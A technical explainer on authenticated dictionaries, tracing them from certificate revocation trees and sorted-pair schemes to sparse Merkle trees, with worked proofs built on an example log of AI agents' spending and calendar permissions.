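# Authenticated Dictionaries and Sparse Merkle Trees: Proving the Current Value of a Key, or Its Absence

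## From a log of events to a provable current value

An authenticated dictionary, also called a verifiable map, is a table of keys and values whose host can prove each answer it gives. The host publishes one short hash that commits it to the entire table. A client who holds that hash can ask for the value under any key and check the reply against a short proof, without storing the table or trusting the host. The host can also prove that a key has no entry. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a 2026 survey by Malvai, Falzon and colleagues, describes the use of authenticated dictionaries in encrypted messaging, where they link user names to encryption keys, in blockchains, where they link accounts to balances, and in outsourced databases and file systems.

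An authenticated dictionary is related to the better-known append-only log, a list that grows only at the end. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates by which websites identify themselves, has run for more than a decade, and modern browsers reject a certificate that no public log contains. Logs have since spread to software releases and, according to transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, to AI models. A log gives good evidence that somebody recorded an event, but much poorer evidence of the current state after all the events. An authenticated dictionary gives good evidence of that state.

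### Hashes, trees and checkpoints

A hash function turns input of any length into a string of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Every authenticated dictionary needs a collision-resistant hash function, one for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Anyone who has kept a document's hash can then detect any substitute by comparing hashes.

A Merkle tree does the same for a list. Each entry has its own hash, called the leaf hash. Hashing the leaf hashes in pairs gives a shorter row of hashes, and repeating this on each new row eventually leaves a single root hash. Changing an entry changes its leaf hash and every hash on the path up to and including the root. *RFC 9162*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's specification of the second version of Certificate Transparency, requires the input to a leaf hash to begin with the byte 0 and the input to any higher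 hash to begin with the byte 1, so that nobody can pass off a pair of inner hashes as an entry.

From time to time, the operator of a log signs the root hash together with the number of entries. Google's *Verifiable Data Structures* calls this signed statement a checkpoint. If an operator issues two incompatible checkpoints, the signatures are evidence that it did so.

### A log of six permissions

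Suppose a company logs every change to what its AI agents are allowed to do, and has logged six changes so far. The last three columns show the state after each change.

| Entry | Recorded event | Procurement limit | Calendar permission | Archive permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The procurement agent may spend 500 dollars | 500 | none | none |
| 1 | The scheduling agent may write to a calendar | 500 | write | none |
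| 2 | The procurement limit rises to 2,000 | 2,000 | write | none |
| 3 | The scheduling agent loses its calendar permission | 2,000 | none | none |
| 4 | The research agent may read an archive | 2,000 | none | read |
| 5 | The procurement limit falls to 800 | 800 | none | read |

The six leaf hashes are h0 to h5. The hash of h0 and h1 joined together is h01, and higher hashes are named the same way. The second row of the tree holds h01, h23 and h45. Above h01 and h23, h0123 covers the first four entries, and the root is the hash of h0123 and h45.

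An inclusion proof for entry 2 consists of the hashes h3, h01 and h45. The verifier hashes the text of entry 2 to get h2, combines h2 with h3 to get h23, combines h01 with h23 to get h0123, and combines h0123 with h45 to get a root. If this root equals the one in the checkpoint, the log contains exactly that text at entry 2. The number of hashes grows with the logarithm of the log's length, so a proof for a log of a million entries has about twenty.

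A consistency proof shows that the log at a later checkpoint begins with the log at an earlier one. Someone who kept the checkpoint of the four-entry log already has h0123. Given h45, she hashes the two together, and if the result is the new root, the six-entry log begins with the same four entries in the same order. Proofs for other sizes may need more hashes, but Laurie and colleagues give an upper bound of ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 for a log of n entries.

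The procurement agent asks a payment service to pay 1,500 dollars. It attaches entry 2, the latest checkpoint and the three hashes as its authority. The service recomputes the root, finds that it matches, and pays. The proof was valid, but the payment exceeded the limit, which entry 5 had lowered to 800 dollars.

Entry 2 is in the log and will stay there because the log is append-only, so the operator can keep proving its inclusion against every future checkpoint without forging anything. A consistency proof would only confirm that entry 2 is still in place. The service needed to verify that no later entry replaces entry 2, and an inclusion proof for one position doesn't show what later entries contain.

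To establish that, the service has to read entries 3, 4 and 5. The checkpoint includes the size of the log, so the service at least knows how many entries to ask for, and it can check each of them against the root. Entries 3 and 4 concern other agents, but the service learns this only by reading them. It could save effort by starting from the end, where entry 5 settles the matter at once, but that is luck. The same backward search takes three entries for the calendar permission, and for an agent that never had any permission it runs through the whole log. (It also works only because each entry states the new limit outright. If entry 5 recorded a cut of 1,200 dollars, the service would have to go back further and add up.)

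Malvai and colleagues say the work of verifying one key's state this way grows linearly with the total number of updates, including updates to other keys. Google calls retrieving a provable current value from a log "impractical". The service could ask the log's operator which entry is the latest, but it would then be trusting the operator again, which the proofs were meant to make unnecessary.

### Where the idea came from

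Certificate authorities faced this problem in the 1990s. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to somebody, valid until a stated date. If the private key leaks or its holder changes jobs, the authority has to revoke the certificate early, but the certificate, like entry 2, still looks valid. Cryptographers working on revocation in the late 1990s defined the authenticated dictionary for this purpose. A trusted authority decides which certificates are revoked, an untrusted directory stores the list, and the directory proves to each user whether a given certificate is on it. Earlier in the decade, theorists had asked the related question of whether a user with a little trusted memory can detect faults in a large memory that she does not control. *Authentic Third-party Data Publication* (Devanbu, Gertz and colleagues, 2000) addressed the same problem for databases. The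 data's owner signs a few hashes, and a publisher who need not be trusted answers the queries. Over the past decade, transparency systems and blockchains have driven most of the development, largely independently of this earlier work.

### The dictionary and its operations

Trillian's *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for Google's open-source log software, points out that a log is already a kind of map. Its keys are the entry numbers, and each one, such as 2, has exactly one provable value. But the payment service needs to look up the procurement agent's spending limit, and an authenticated dictionary lets the writer use the name of that limit as the key. After entry 5, the company's table has two rows: the procurement agent's spending limit, with the value 800, and the research agent's archive permission, with the value "read". The calendar permission has no row because, in this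 example, a revocation deletes it.

Malvai and colleagues define the dictionary by its operations. The commit operation takes a table and produces a short commitment, in most designs the root hash of a tree or a hash that includes it, and any internal state the server needs to keep. The update operation takes the current state and a batch of insertions, deletions and changes. It checks the batch against a rule the designers fixed in advance, such as that version numbers only go up, and produces the next commitment with a proof that the update was correct. If the batch breaks the rule, the operation returns an error and no commitment. Each published state is one epoch.

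Lookup takes a key and returns its value with a proof. If the table has no such key, it returns ⊥ with a proof of absence. Verification takes a commitment, a key, a value and a proof, and returns 1 or 0. A separate check for updates takes a run of successive commitments with their update proofs and accepts or rejects the run.

An ordinary client only needs to verify lookups, so it doesn't have to read the log. The payment service, for example, has the commitment to the table as it stood after entry 5. It asks for the procurement limit, receives 800 and a proof, checks the proof against the commitment, and refuses to pay 1,500.

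The answer is worth having because of a property that the survey names value binding: two verified answers for one key under one commitment must agree. More exactly, an adversary with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of producing a commitment com, a key k, two different values v₁ and v₂, and two proofs π₁ and π₂ such that

Verify(com, k, v₁, π₁) = 1 and Verify(com, k, v₂, π₂) = 1.

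In the full definition the adversary must also supply a valid chain of update proofs that leads to com.

For a Merkle tree, value binding follows from collision resistance, provided that each key has only one possible place in the tree. Suppose that two proofs put 800 and 2,000 in the same place under the same root. Both computations end in the same root hash, so we can compare them from the root down. If the inputs to that last hash differ, somebody has found a collision. If they are identical, the two computations also share a result one level down, and we repeat the comparison there. The inputs differ at the leaf, so there must be a collision at some level. This argument does not apply to the log above, because the procurement limit appears at entries 0, 2 and 5, and each entry has a valid proof.

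Value binding prevents the payment service from seeing 2,000 while the finance department sees 800, as long as both check against the same commitment. However, the server can still commit to a wrong table. If it commits to 2,000 after entry 5, everyone receives a valid proof of that wrong value.

Value binding also does not connect one commitment with another. A server can show different commitments to different clients, which is called a split view, or answer from an old commitment. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that certificate logs are also vulnerable to split views. Clients of a log can efficiently check that the checkpoints they receive are consistent, but transparency.dev's *Verifying Evolution of Logs vs Maps* explains that maps have no efficient equivalent. Google therefore answers "No" to whether a key's current value is provable in a map on its own, and "Yes, efficiently" only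 for a map that its operator derives from a log by a fixed rule.

Differences in how clients write a key can also cause them to see different values. If the payment service looks up "procurement-agent" and the finance department watches "Procurement Agent", the two may find different limits, even though every proof verifies. Trillian's documentation treats this as equivalent to a split view, but easier to mount, since the attacker doesn't have to maintain two incompatible root hashes. The remedy is a precise rule that permits only one form of each key and that every client implements identically.

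### Who writes, who serves and who checks

The writer, in the example the manager who decides spending limits, sets values. The server stores the table, publishes commitments and answers lookups. The client, here the payment service, looks up values and acts on them.

Auditors and monitors both watch the server but check different things. An auditor checks that each new epoch follows from the last by the rules. This check is purely syntactic, so she need not know what a spending limit is, and if it fails, she has cryptographic evidence that she can show to anyone. One honest auditor is enough for detection. A monitor checks whether the values under particular keys are correct. The finance department could monitor the procurement limit, since it knows the figure should be 800. If it finds 2,000, it can raise the alarm, but it usually cannot prove to outsiders that the figure is wrong, because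 the reasons lie outside the table. Usage varies, and transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* uses "auditors" for both roles.

Deployments differ widely in which of these parties they have to trust, and Malvai and colleagues classify the field by that difference. They searched two decades of publications in security, databases and cryptography for work on the design, analysis or deployment of authenticated dictionaries, and excluded papers that deal only with related tools such as plain logs. The remaining schemes, more than thirty in all, fall into five trust models.

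Private outsourced storage is the simplest model. One party writes the table, keeps the commitment and does all the reading, while an untrusted server only stores the data. Public outsourced storage also has a single writer, but it adds other readers, who check answers against commitments the writer has signed. The self-sovereign model has many writers, each of whom signs the changes to her own keys. A writer who loses her signing key can no longer update her own values, but the other writers can still update theirs.

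The other two models do not rely on a trusted source of data. The server signs the commitments itself, and writers do not sign their changes. Audited transparency relies on at least one honest auditor to check the updates, as in WhatsApp's directory of encryption keys. In the plain transparency model, clients audit the updates themselves, but the survey found no public deployment that works without outside auditors. Both models need a public bulletin board, a channel outside the server's control that gives all clients the same commitment.

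For the company with the six-entry log, the choice of model determines what each side can prove in a dispute. If the manager signs every change to the procurement limit, a server that raises it to 2,000 on its own cannot produce her signature, and any outsider can confirm that. If the server applies unsigned requests that it attributes to her, she can discover the false limit but cannot prove that she never asked for it. Likewise, the operator of an honest server cannot prove that she requested a change.

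## Proving absence with a sorted list

After entry 5, when the scheduling agent asks a calendar service to add a meeting, the service needs proof that the company's table has no row for the calendar permission. If the leaves of a Merkle tree are in arbitrary order, any of them could hold that key, so the service would have to check them all. Sorting the keys helps because a missing key then belongs in only one place, between two particular neighbours.

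Suppose the company numbers its keys, with 20 for the procurement limit, 30 for the calendar permission and 50 for the archive permission. The table contains 20 and 50. A proof that 20 and 50 are neighbours in the sorted list also proves that 30 is absent.

### Certificate revocation trees

The cryptographer Paul Kocher worked this out for revoked certificates. Authorities at the time signed each revocation list as a whole, so a user had to download all of it to verify that one certificate was not there. A list of several million revoked certificates runs to many megabytes.

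Kocher's patent *Apparatus and method for demonstrating and confirming the status*, filed in May 1996, divides the work between two parties. The first, the tree issuer, sorts the identifiers of the revoked certificates and adds a marker at each end of the list. Each pair of adjacent entries defines a range with no entry inside it. These ranges become the leaves of a Merkle tree, and the tree issuer signs the root hash together with the date. With 0 and 99 as markers, the company's table gives the ranges (0, 20), (20, 50) and (50, 99).

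The second party, the confirmation issuer, answers queries. When asked about 30, it sends the range (20, 50), the hashes that connect this range to the root, and the signed root. The verifier checks the signature and the date, recomputes the root, and compares 30 with the two ends of the range. A value equal to either end would be on the list, but 30 lies strictly between them, so it is not on the list.

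The confirmation issuer signs nothing and needs no private key, so it can run on insecure hardware. A certificate's holder can also fetch the confirmation in advance and present it with the certificate. Proofs are about as short as inclusion proofs in a log with the same number of entries. Building a tree of n leaves takes 2n − 1 hash operations. *On certificate revocation and validation* (Kocher, 1998) presented this structure as the certificate revocation tree.

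### Trees that are cheaper to change

Kocher's ranges are sorted, so a newly revoked certificate near the beginning of the list shifts nearly every later range by one place, and most of the tree needs new hashes. Naor and Nissim (1998) point out in the *Authenticated dictionaries* section of their paper on certificate revocation that the work of an update depends on the size of the whole list, however few certificates have changed.

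They replaced the fixed tree with a 2-3 tree, a search tree in which every inner node has two or three children and all leaves are equally far from the root. An insertion or deletion changes only nodes on or next to one path, so the number of hashes the authority must recompute grows with the logarithm of the list's length. The authority signs the new root with the tree's height and the time of the update, because a dishonest directory could otherwise replay old proofs.

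Each leaf of this tree holds a single key, so an absence proof has to show two leaves and prove that they are adjacent. The verifier checks that the two paths split into neighbouring children of some node, and that below that node the left path always takes the last child and the right path always takes the first. A proof with two paths can be up to twice as large as a proof with one. To avoid this, Naor and Nissim suggest storing two consecutive serial numbers in each leaf, which is the same as Kocher's range.

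A few years later Michael Goodrich and Roberto Tamassia did the same with skip lists, which need no rebalancing. A skip list is a stack of sorted lists. The bottom list holds every key, and coin flips decide which keys also appear in the list above, so each list has about half as many keys as the one below. A search starts at the top, moves right until the next key would be too large, then drops down a list and continues. In the authenticated version, each node has a hash that covers the nodes a search could reach next, and the hash of the top-left node commits to the whole skip list. The search for a missing key ends between its two neighbours in the bottom list, and the hashes along the way are the proof. The proof's expected length is logarithmic in the number of keys, as in the 2-3 tree, but the code for updates is simpler.

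### Inserting and deleting a pair

Laurie and Kasper's *Revocation Transparency* removes the need to keep the leaves in order. A pair such as (20, 50) shows that 50 is the next key after 20, so the pair can be anywhere in the tree. To insert a key w, the server finds the pair (x, y) with x < w < y, replaces it with (x, w), and puts (w, y) in a free place. To delete w, it finds (x, w) and (w, y), replaces the first with (x, y), and overwrites the second with a null value. A later insertion can reuse the null leaf.

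Suppose entry 6 of the company's log restores the scheduling agent's calendar permission, and entry 7 revokes it. The tree has four places, one of which is free at the start.

| Place | After entry 5 | After entry 6 inserts 30 | After entry 7 deletes 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 20) | (0, 20) | (0, 20) |
| 1 | (20, 50) | (20, 30) | (20, 50) |
| 2 | (50, 99) | (50, 99) | (50, 99) |
| 3 | null | (30, 50) | null |

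An auditor who knows only the old and the new root can check the insertion. The server sends her the old pair (20, 50) and the two hashes on its path, and she confirms that they give the old root. She then replaces the pair with (20, 30) and computes an intermediate root from the same two hashes. The server also sends her the hashes on the path from place 3. With a null leaf in that place, they must give the intermediate root, and with (30, 50) they must give the new root. Because the neighbouring hashes stay the same in each step, nothing else in the tree can have changed. Finally, she checks that 20 < 30 < 50. If the old pairs covered everything from 0 to 99 without gaps or overlaps, the new pairs do too.

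For the deletion, she follows the same two paths and checks that the pairs the server joins meet at 30. Without this check, the server could join (0, 20) to (30, 50) and write (0, 50) into the tree. The pair (20, 30) would still be there, so the server could use it to prove that key 20 is present and use (0, 50) to prove that it is absent.

For a list of N keys, each change requires two paths of about log₂ N hashes each. Laurie and Kasper thought this method was probably less efficient than their other proposal, the sparse Merkle tree, which needs only one path because it gives every possible key its own leaf. But they said the sorted pairs behave better in the worst case.

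### When nobody checks the order

If nobody checks its tree, a server can create an overlap without a faulty deletion. After entry 7, the company's server could leave (20, 30) and (30, 50) where they are and add (20, 50) in another place. It could then use (20, 30) to prove to the calendar service that key 30 is present, so the service accepts the meeting, and use (20, 50) to prove to the security team that 30 is absent. Both proofs verify against the same root, without any hash collision. The argument for value binding relied on each key having only one possible place, and 30 now has several.

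Buldas, Laud and Lipmaa (2000) demonstrated the attack on trees with one key in each leaf in *Accountable Certificate Management using Undeniable Attestations*. In their example, the leaves are 10, 40, 20 and 30, in that order. The path to the third leaf proves that 20 is present. The paths to the first two leaves prove that 10 and 40 are neighbours, and therefore that 20 is absent. According to Buldas, Laud and Lipmaa, certificate revocation trees had no known weakness until then.

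Kocher, like Naor and Nissim, assumed that the authority builds the tree honestly, which is reasonable when the same authority decides what to revoke. Buldas and colleagues wanted evidence that would hold up decades later, for instance in a dispute over a signed loan agreement after the certificate authority had gone bankrupt. In the journal version, *Eliminating counterevidence with applications to accountable certificate management* (2002), they argue that a judge cannot act on a proof if anyone, including the authority, could have produced a contradictory one.

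They therefore require a scheme to be undeniable, which amounts to value binding for membership. It must be infeasible to find a commitment that has both a valid proof that a key is in the set and a valid proof that it is not, even though the adversary can choose the commitment. A sorted tree meets only a weaker condition, which assumes that an honest party computed the commitment from an actual set.

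If the authority isn't trusted, somebody has to check that the keys are in order. Each client could do this by downloading all the keys and rebuilding the tree, but for n keys this takes about n − 1 hash operations per verification, and it's impossible for past epochs if nobody kept the old keys.

Auditors can share that work by checking every insertion and deletion, starting from a tree with the single pair (0, 99). They cannot skip an epoch, because an overlap that enters the tree in one unchecked update can remain even if every later update is correct. An auditor who starts late must read the full set of pairs once before she can rely on the step-by-step checks. Kocher's patent already mentions third parties who confirm that the tree issuer constructed the ranges properly. The calendar service is protected only if it waits for an auditor to approve an epoch before acting on its root.

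Buldas and colleagues proposed the third possibility, which lets each client check the order of the keys on her own path. Each node of their search tree holds a key, and the node's hash covers the hash of its left child, that key and the hash of its right child, with a special symbol for a missing child. In a tree with 20 at the root, 10 on its left, 30 on its right, and 40 to the right of 30, the server proves that 25 is absent by showing 20, where the search turns right, and then 30, where it turns left and finds no child. The client checks both turns. If the server had hidden a node for 25 somewhere to the left of 20, a proof that 25 is present would fail, because its path turns left at the root even though 25 is greater than 20.

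The root-down comparison that proves value binding also works here, because two proofs that agree on a node's hash also agree on its key and so follow the same branch. This protection holds even if no auditor ever checks the tree. But proofs are on average about twice as long as in a sorted hash tree, though Buldas and colleagues give a compression method that can shorten them by up to half under ideal conditions.

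### Indexed Merkle trees and succinct proofs

Kocher's ranges and Laurie and Kasper's pairs record only whether a key is on a list. An authenticated dictionary also needs values, which an indexed Merkle tree adds. Each leaf stores a key, its value and the next larger key. After entry 5, the company's leaves are (0, –, 20), (20, 800, 50) and (50, read, 99). The middle leaf proves that the procurement limit is 800 and that the calendar permission, key 30, has no value. Changing a value alters one leaf and needs only one path. Inserting a key works as before, with the new leaf in the next free place.

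The root therefore depends on the order of insertion. If the company inserts 20 and then 50, the leaves end up in the order just given. If it inserts 50 first, the leaf for 50 comes before the leaf for 20, and the root is different although the table is the same. Recomputing the root therefore requires the history as well as the current table.

*Transparency Dictionaries with Succinct Proofs of Correct Operation* (Tzialla, Kothapalli and colleagues) introduced indexed Merkle trees for Verdict, a dictionary whose server proves that it carried out reads and updates correctly. Verdict uses a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), a short proof that a computation was correct, which a verifier can check without repeating the computation. For many SNARKs, the designer must first write the computation as a circuit, a fixed set of arithmetic constraints. Each hash adds constraints,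 and more constraints make the proof slower to produce.

The amount of computation therefore depends largely on the depth of the tree. In an indexed tree, the depth depends on how many entries the designer wants room for, and 32 levels are enough for about four billion. In a plain sparse Merkle tree, it depends on the length of the keys, which for SHA-256 means 256 levels. Following one path takes 32 hashes in the indexed tree and 256 in the sparse tree. An insertion into the indexed tree uses two paths, each computed once with the old leaf and once with the new, for a total of 128 hashes. An insertion into the sparse tree computes one path twice, which takes 512 hashes. Outside a circuit the gap is much smaller, since a server can skip the empty parts of a sparse tree. The indexed tree also has to compare keys inside the circuit to establish that 20 < 30 < 50, which offsets some of the reduction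 in hashing.

Plasencia (2026), in *LeanIMT+*, presented a newer tree for membership and non-membership proofs in June 2026, on the same day as a post about revoking digital credentials. Measurements exist for LeanIMT, a related tree that proves only membership. *Merkle Tree-Based Revocation Mechanisms for Verifiable Credentials* compares it with a sparse Merkle tree on a laptop with an Apple M2 Pro chip:

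| Measurement | LeanIMT | Sparse Merkle tree |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a member in a browser, tree of 1,024 members | 0.12 ms | 2.67 ms |
| Producing a zero-knowledge proof in a browser, same tree | 300 ms | 456 ms |
| Inserting a leaf through a smart contract (gas, the fee unit for computation on Ethereum) | 181,006 | 1,006,644 |

A zero-knowledge proof hides the data behind it, here the credential. The sparse tree's circuit has about 1,560 to 1,710 more constraints at every depth tested, which makes it over four times as large in the smallest trees but only 1.22 times as large at depth 32.

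These figures are weak evidence about LeanIMT+ because LeanIMT does none of the work that absence proofs require. The sparse tree is still the recommended choice in the same comparison for anyone who needs absence proofs. However, the circuit tests stop at depth 32, while sparse trees in practice usually have 64 to 256 levels, so the tests leave out much of the benefit of a shallower tree.

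## Sparse Merkle trees

In a sorted tree, the same key can appear in more than one place, so somebody has to check the order of the leaves. Laurie and Kasper avoided this in the other half of their proposal by fixing the place of every key in advance. Their sparse Merkle tree has a leaf for every possible 256-bit key. The server proves that a key is present by showing what its leaf contains, or that it is absent by showing that the leaf is empty. Since each key has only one place, the contradictory proofs that Buldas and colleagues found in unsorted trees would require a hash collision in a sparse Merkle tree, even if no auditor checks the tree.

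A tree with 2^256 leaves is far too large to store or to hash leaf by leaf. But nearly all the leaves are empty, and all empty leaves have the same content, so nearly all the hashes at any given height are identical. The server needs to compute that shared hash only once for each height. Laurie and Kasper had found no earlier description of this mechanism and believed it was new.

### Default hashes and the recursion

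Let H be the hash function, and let the leaves have height 0 and the root height 256. The default hash E(i) is the hash of an entirely empty subtree of height i:

E(0) = H(empty)

E(i+1) = H(E(i), E(i))

The complete list takes 257 hash operations and about 8 kB of storage, and every client can compute its own copy. The last element, E(256), is the root hash of an empty table. *V'CER* (Koisser, Tsudik and colleagues, 2022), a scheme for checking certificates on satellites and other poorly connected devices, defines the empty leaf in this way. Laurie and Kasper's code uses the character "0" for a valid certificate and "1" for a revoked one. They note that any repeated value would work, or even a repeating pattern, because the method depends on repetition rather than emptiness.

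A short recursive function computes the root of a table that does have entries:

```
root(i, entries):
    if entries is empty:
        return E(i)
    if i = 0:
        return the leaf hash of the only entry
    left  = the entries whose next key bit is 0
    right = the entries whose next key bit is 1
    return H(root(i-1, left), root(i-1, right))
```

The server calls root(256, table). The function divides the entries by the first bit of their keys, then by the second, and so on. When it reaches a subtree without entries, it returns the default hash and goes no deeper. Laurie and Kasper keep the keys in a sorted list so that a binary search can quickly find the boundary between left and right, but no proof depends on the sorting.

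Each key has 256 inner nodes above it, including the root, so a table of N keys needs at most 256 × N inner hashes. The actual number is lower because the paths share their upper nodes. For a table of 2^20 random keys, about a million, the function computes roughly 236 inner hashes per key, or 248 million in all. The server does this work once and afterwards recomputes only the paths that change.

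### Two proofs from the permission log

With keys of only four bits, the tree has 16 leaves and its root is at height 4. Suppose the research agent's archive permission has the key 0011 and the procurement agent's spending limit has the key 1011. The scheduling agent's calendar permission has the key 0110, and its leaf has been empty since entry 3 of the company's log revoked the permission. The first bit of a key selects the left half of the tree if it is 0 and the right half if it is 1, and each later bit selects half of the remaining leaves in the same way.

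Let R be the leaf hash of the value "read" and P the leaf hash of the value 800. The name n00 stands for the inner node above all keys that begin with 00, and the other names work the same way. After entry 5, the server computes

n00 = H(E(1), H(E(0), R))

n0 = H(n00, E(2))

n1 = H(H(E(1), H(E(0), P)), E(2))

root = H(n0, n1)

To check a leaf, a client needs its sibling (the other node under the same parent) and the sibling of each node further up the path. The table lists these siblings for the procurement limit, which is present, and the calendar permission, which is absent.

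| Height | Sibling on the path of 1011 | Its hash | Sibling on the path of 0110 | Its hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaf 1010 | E(0) | Leaf 0111 | E(0) |
| 1 | Leaves 1000 and 1001 | E(1) | Leaves 0100 and 0101 | E(1) |
| 2 | Leaves 1100 to 1111 | E(2) | Leaves 0000 to 0011 | n00 |
| 3 | Leaves 0000 to 0111 | n0 | Leaves 1000 to 1111 | n1 |

The payment service already has the default hashes, so the server sends only n0 and a bitmap with one bit for each height. Read from the leaf upwards, the bitmap is 0001. A 0 means the sibling is the default hash for that height, and a 1 means the proof contains the sibling. The payment service hashes the value 800 to get P and computes H(E(0), P). It then hashes the result with E(1) on the left, hashes that result with E(2) on the right, and finally hashes with n0 on the left. The bits of the key determine the side each time. If the last result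 equals the root hash in the checkpoint, the limit is 800.

For the calendar permission, the server sends n00 and n1 with the bitmap 0011. The calendar service already has E(1) = H(E(0), E(0)) and E(2) = H(E(1), E(1)) in its list, so it can start from E(2) instead of the empty leaf. It computes H(n00, E(2)) to get n0 and H(n0, n1) to get the root. If that root matches the checkpoint, the leaf for 0110 is empty and the scheduling agent may not write to the calendar.

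In a full-size tree the bitmap has 256 bits, or 32 bytes. *Optimizing sparse Merkle trees*, a post on a research forum for the Ethereum blockchain, includes a few lines of code that compress and restore proofs this way, except that a 1 marks an omitted hash. In the replies, developers from the identity project iden3 describe a variant that sets the hash of every empty subtree to 0, whatever its height. Their programs then need no list of default hashes, which saves reads and writes when a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) checks a proof. The variant is safe as long as nobody can find an input that hashes to 0.

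Proofs like the calendar service's are useful wherever a missing record would change a decision. *F-PKI* (Chuat and Krähenbühl, 2021) proposes that a browser reject a website's certificate if it conflicts with one from an authority the browser trusts more. This only works if the browser can check that nobody is hiding such a certificate from it. Servers therefore collect certificates from the public logs into a sparse Merkle tree and use it to prove which certificates do and do not exist for a given domain name.

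### Changing a leaf

Entry 6 of the log restores the scheduling agent's calendar permission, so leaf 0110 now holds the value "write", with the leaf hash W. The siblings on its path remain as they were. An auditor who has just used them to confirm the old root can use them again for the new one:

| Height reached | With the empty leaf | With "write" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | E(0) | W |
| 1 | E(1) | a = H(W, E(0)) |
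| 2 | E(2) | b = H(E(1), a) |
| 3 | n0 = H(n00, E(2)) | c = H(n00, b) |
| 4 | old root = H(n0, n1) | new root = H(c, n1) |

A change to any other leaf would have altered one of the siblings, so if both results match the published root hashes, exactly one leaf has changed and the auditor has nothing else to check.

When entry 7 revokes the permission, the leaf becomes empty again and the root returns to its old value. Unlike the root of an indexed Merkle tree, this root depends only on the current table. The drawback is that a brief change leaves no trace in the root. Laurie and Kasper describe an attack that exploits this, and countering it requires an append-only log.

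A batch of changes takes a little more care. Suppose one update restores the calendar permission and raises the procurement limit. The sibling n1 in the proof for 0110 covers the procurement limit, so it changes too, and the auditor cannot reuse its old value. She has to merge the proofs for 0110 and 1011 into one partial tree, replace both leaves and compute the new root from the bottom up. *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* (Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin, 2018) applies this to blockchains. It defines a function that takes the old root, a transaction and proofs for every entry the transaction reads or writes. The function returns the new root, or an error if the transaction is illegal or the proofs omit something the function needs. A client that stores no account balances can therefore recompute the effect of a disputed transaction and reject the block if its root is wrong.

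Every update also makes older proofs out of date. After entry 6, the procurement limit is still 800, but its old proof contains n0, and the new root is computed with c in its place. The holder of the proof does not have to ask the server for a new one, because c is among the hashes that the auditor has just computed. Anyone who sees the changed path can replace n0 with c to make the proof valid again.

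Koisser and colleagues use the fixed positions in a sparse Merkle tree to let devices repair each other's proofs. Each device stores a proof that its own certificate is valid. A satellite that missed an update while out of contact can often repair its proof with help from a device that has current data, without contacting the certificate authority. In their large-scale simulations, this cut requests to the authority by over 93 percent. They also keep a separate tree for each week in which certificates expire. For certificates that last a year, this means 52 roots, or about 1.7 kB, and a change in one tree leaves the proofs in the other 51 valid.

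### How large a proof is

In the 4-bit example, one proof needed a single hash and the other needed two. For a table of realistic size we can calculate the average. Take a random key that is absent from a table of N random keys, and consider the sibling at depth i on its path, where the two children of the root are at depth 1. This sibling covers a fraction 2^−i of all possible keys. One key of the table falls outside it with probability 1 − 2^−i, and all N of them do with probability (1 − 2^−i)^N. The sibling is non-default if at least one key falls inside. Adding up the depths gives the expected number of hashes in the proof:

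S(N) = Σ [1 − (1 − 2^−i)^N] for i = 1 to 256, which is about log₂ N + 0.33.

With N = 2^20, the sibling at depth 16 contains 16 keys on average, so it is almost certainly occupied, as are the fifteen siblings above it. The probability is still 0.98 at depth 18, then drops to 0.86, 0.63, 0.39 and 0.22 at the next four depths, and roughly halves with each further step. The sum is 20.33. If the table doubles in size, the whole pattern moves down by one depth and the sum grows by one, which explains the logarithm. The constant is γ/ln 2 − 1/2, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. (The exact sum oscillates around this value, but by far too little to matter.)

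Each hash takes 32 bytes, and the bitmap adds another 32:

| Keys in the table | Expected non-default siblings | Compressed proof | Uncompressed proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^10, about a thousand | 10.33 | 363 bytes | 8,192 bytes |
| 2^20, about a million | 20.33 | 683 bytes | 8,192 bytes |
| 2^30, about a billion | 30.33 | 1,003 bytes | 8,192 bytes |

Proofs of presence are almost the same size as proofs of absence, since a key in the table has N − 1 other keys around it instead of N. Proofs much longer than average are very rare. In a table of a million random keys, a given key has about a one-in-a-million chance of having any occupied sibling below depth 40.

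Compression makes the proof shorter, but it does not reduce the work of verifying that a key is present. The client still has to hash from the leaf to the root in 256 steps, most of which use default hashes from her own list. Verifying an absence proof takes less work because she can start from the default hash just below the point where the path meets the first occupied sibling, as the calendar service did with E(2). In a table of a million keys, this leaves about 21 steps on average.

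### What the server keeps in memory

To answer a query, the server follows the path from the root towards the requested key and collects the hash of each subtree it does not enter. If it has stored no inner hashes, it must compute each one with the recursive function. The sibling at depth 1 covers half of the table, so with a million keys a single proof would take nearly as many hashes as building the tree, which takes about 248 million. If the server stores the hash of every occupied node instead, it can look up all the siblings, but the hashes take up 7.9 GB for a table that might be only a few dozen megabytes.

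A cache of the upper levels avoids both extremes. The nodes down to depth 20 number about two million and take 67 MB, and the server can look up the first 20 siblings directly. The deeper siblings on a random path contain, on average, a single key between them, and hashing upwards from that key takes at most 235 steps. To use the cache, the recursive function only has to check for a stored hash before it splits the entries. Östersjö's thesis *Sparse Merkle Trees* (2016) presents an abstract model of caching strategies that lets the operator trade time for space. By 2016, software with a cache smaller than the table it authenticated could produce proofs of presence or absence in under 4 milliseconds, using SHA-512 shortened to 256 bits.

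The forum post on optimisation describes a server that stores each inner node as a record of its two children, so every new key adds as many as 256 records and finding a value takes 256 disk reads. The post recommends storing any subtree with only one entry as a single record containing the key, the value and the subtree's hash. This reduces the number of reads to about log₂ N, and storing four levels of the tree together reduces it by a further factor of three to four.

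None of this affects the root hash. Two servers can store the same table in completely different ways and still publish identical roots and identical proofs, and an operator can change the storage format without telling any client. (The trees in the next section also shorten the hashed path itself, so they have different roots.)

### Hashing the keys

The keys in the example were arbitrary four-bit strings, but the keys in a real table are names such as "procurement-agent/limit". Google takes the SHA-256 hash of the name and uses it, read as a 256-bit number, as the position of the leaf. Names of any length then fit into the tree, and two names share a leaf only if somebody finds a collision. *CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015), which describes a directory of encryption keys for messaging services, guards against even that case by including the name itself in the leaf, so that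 a client can see whose entry it is.

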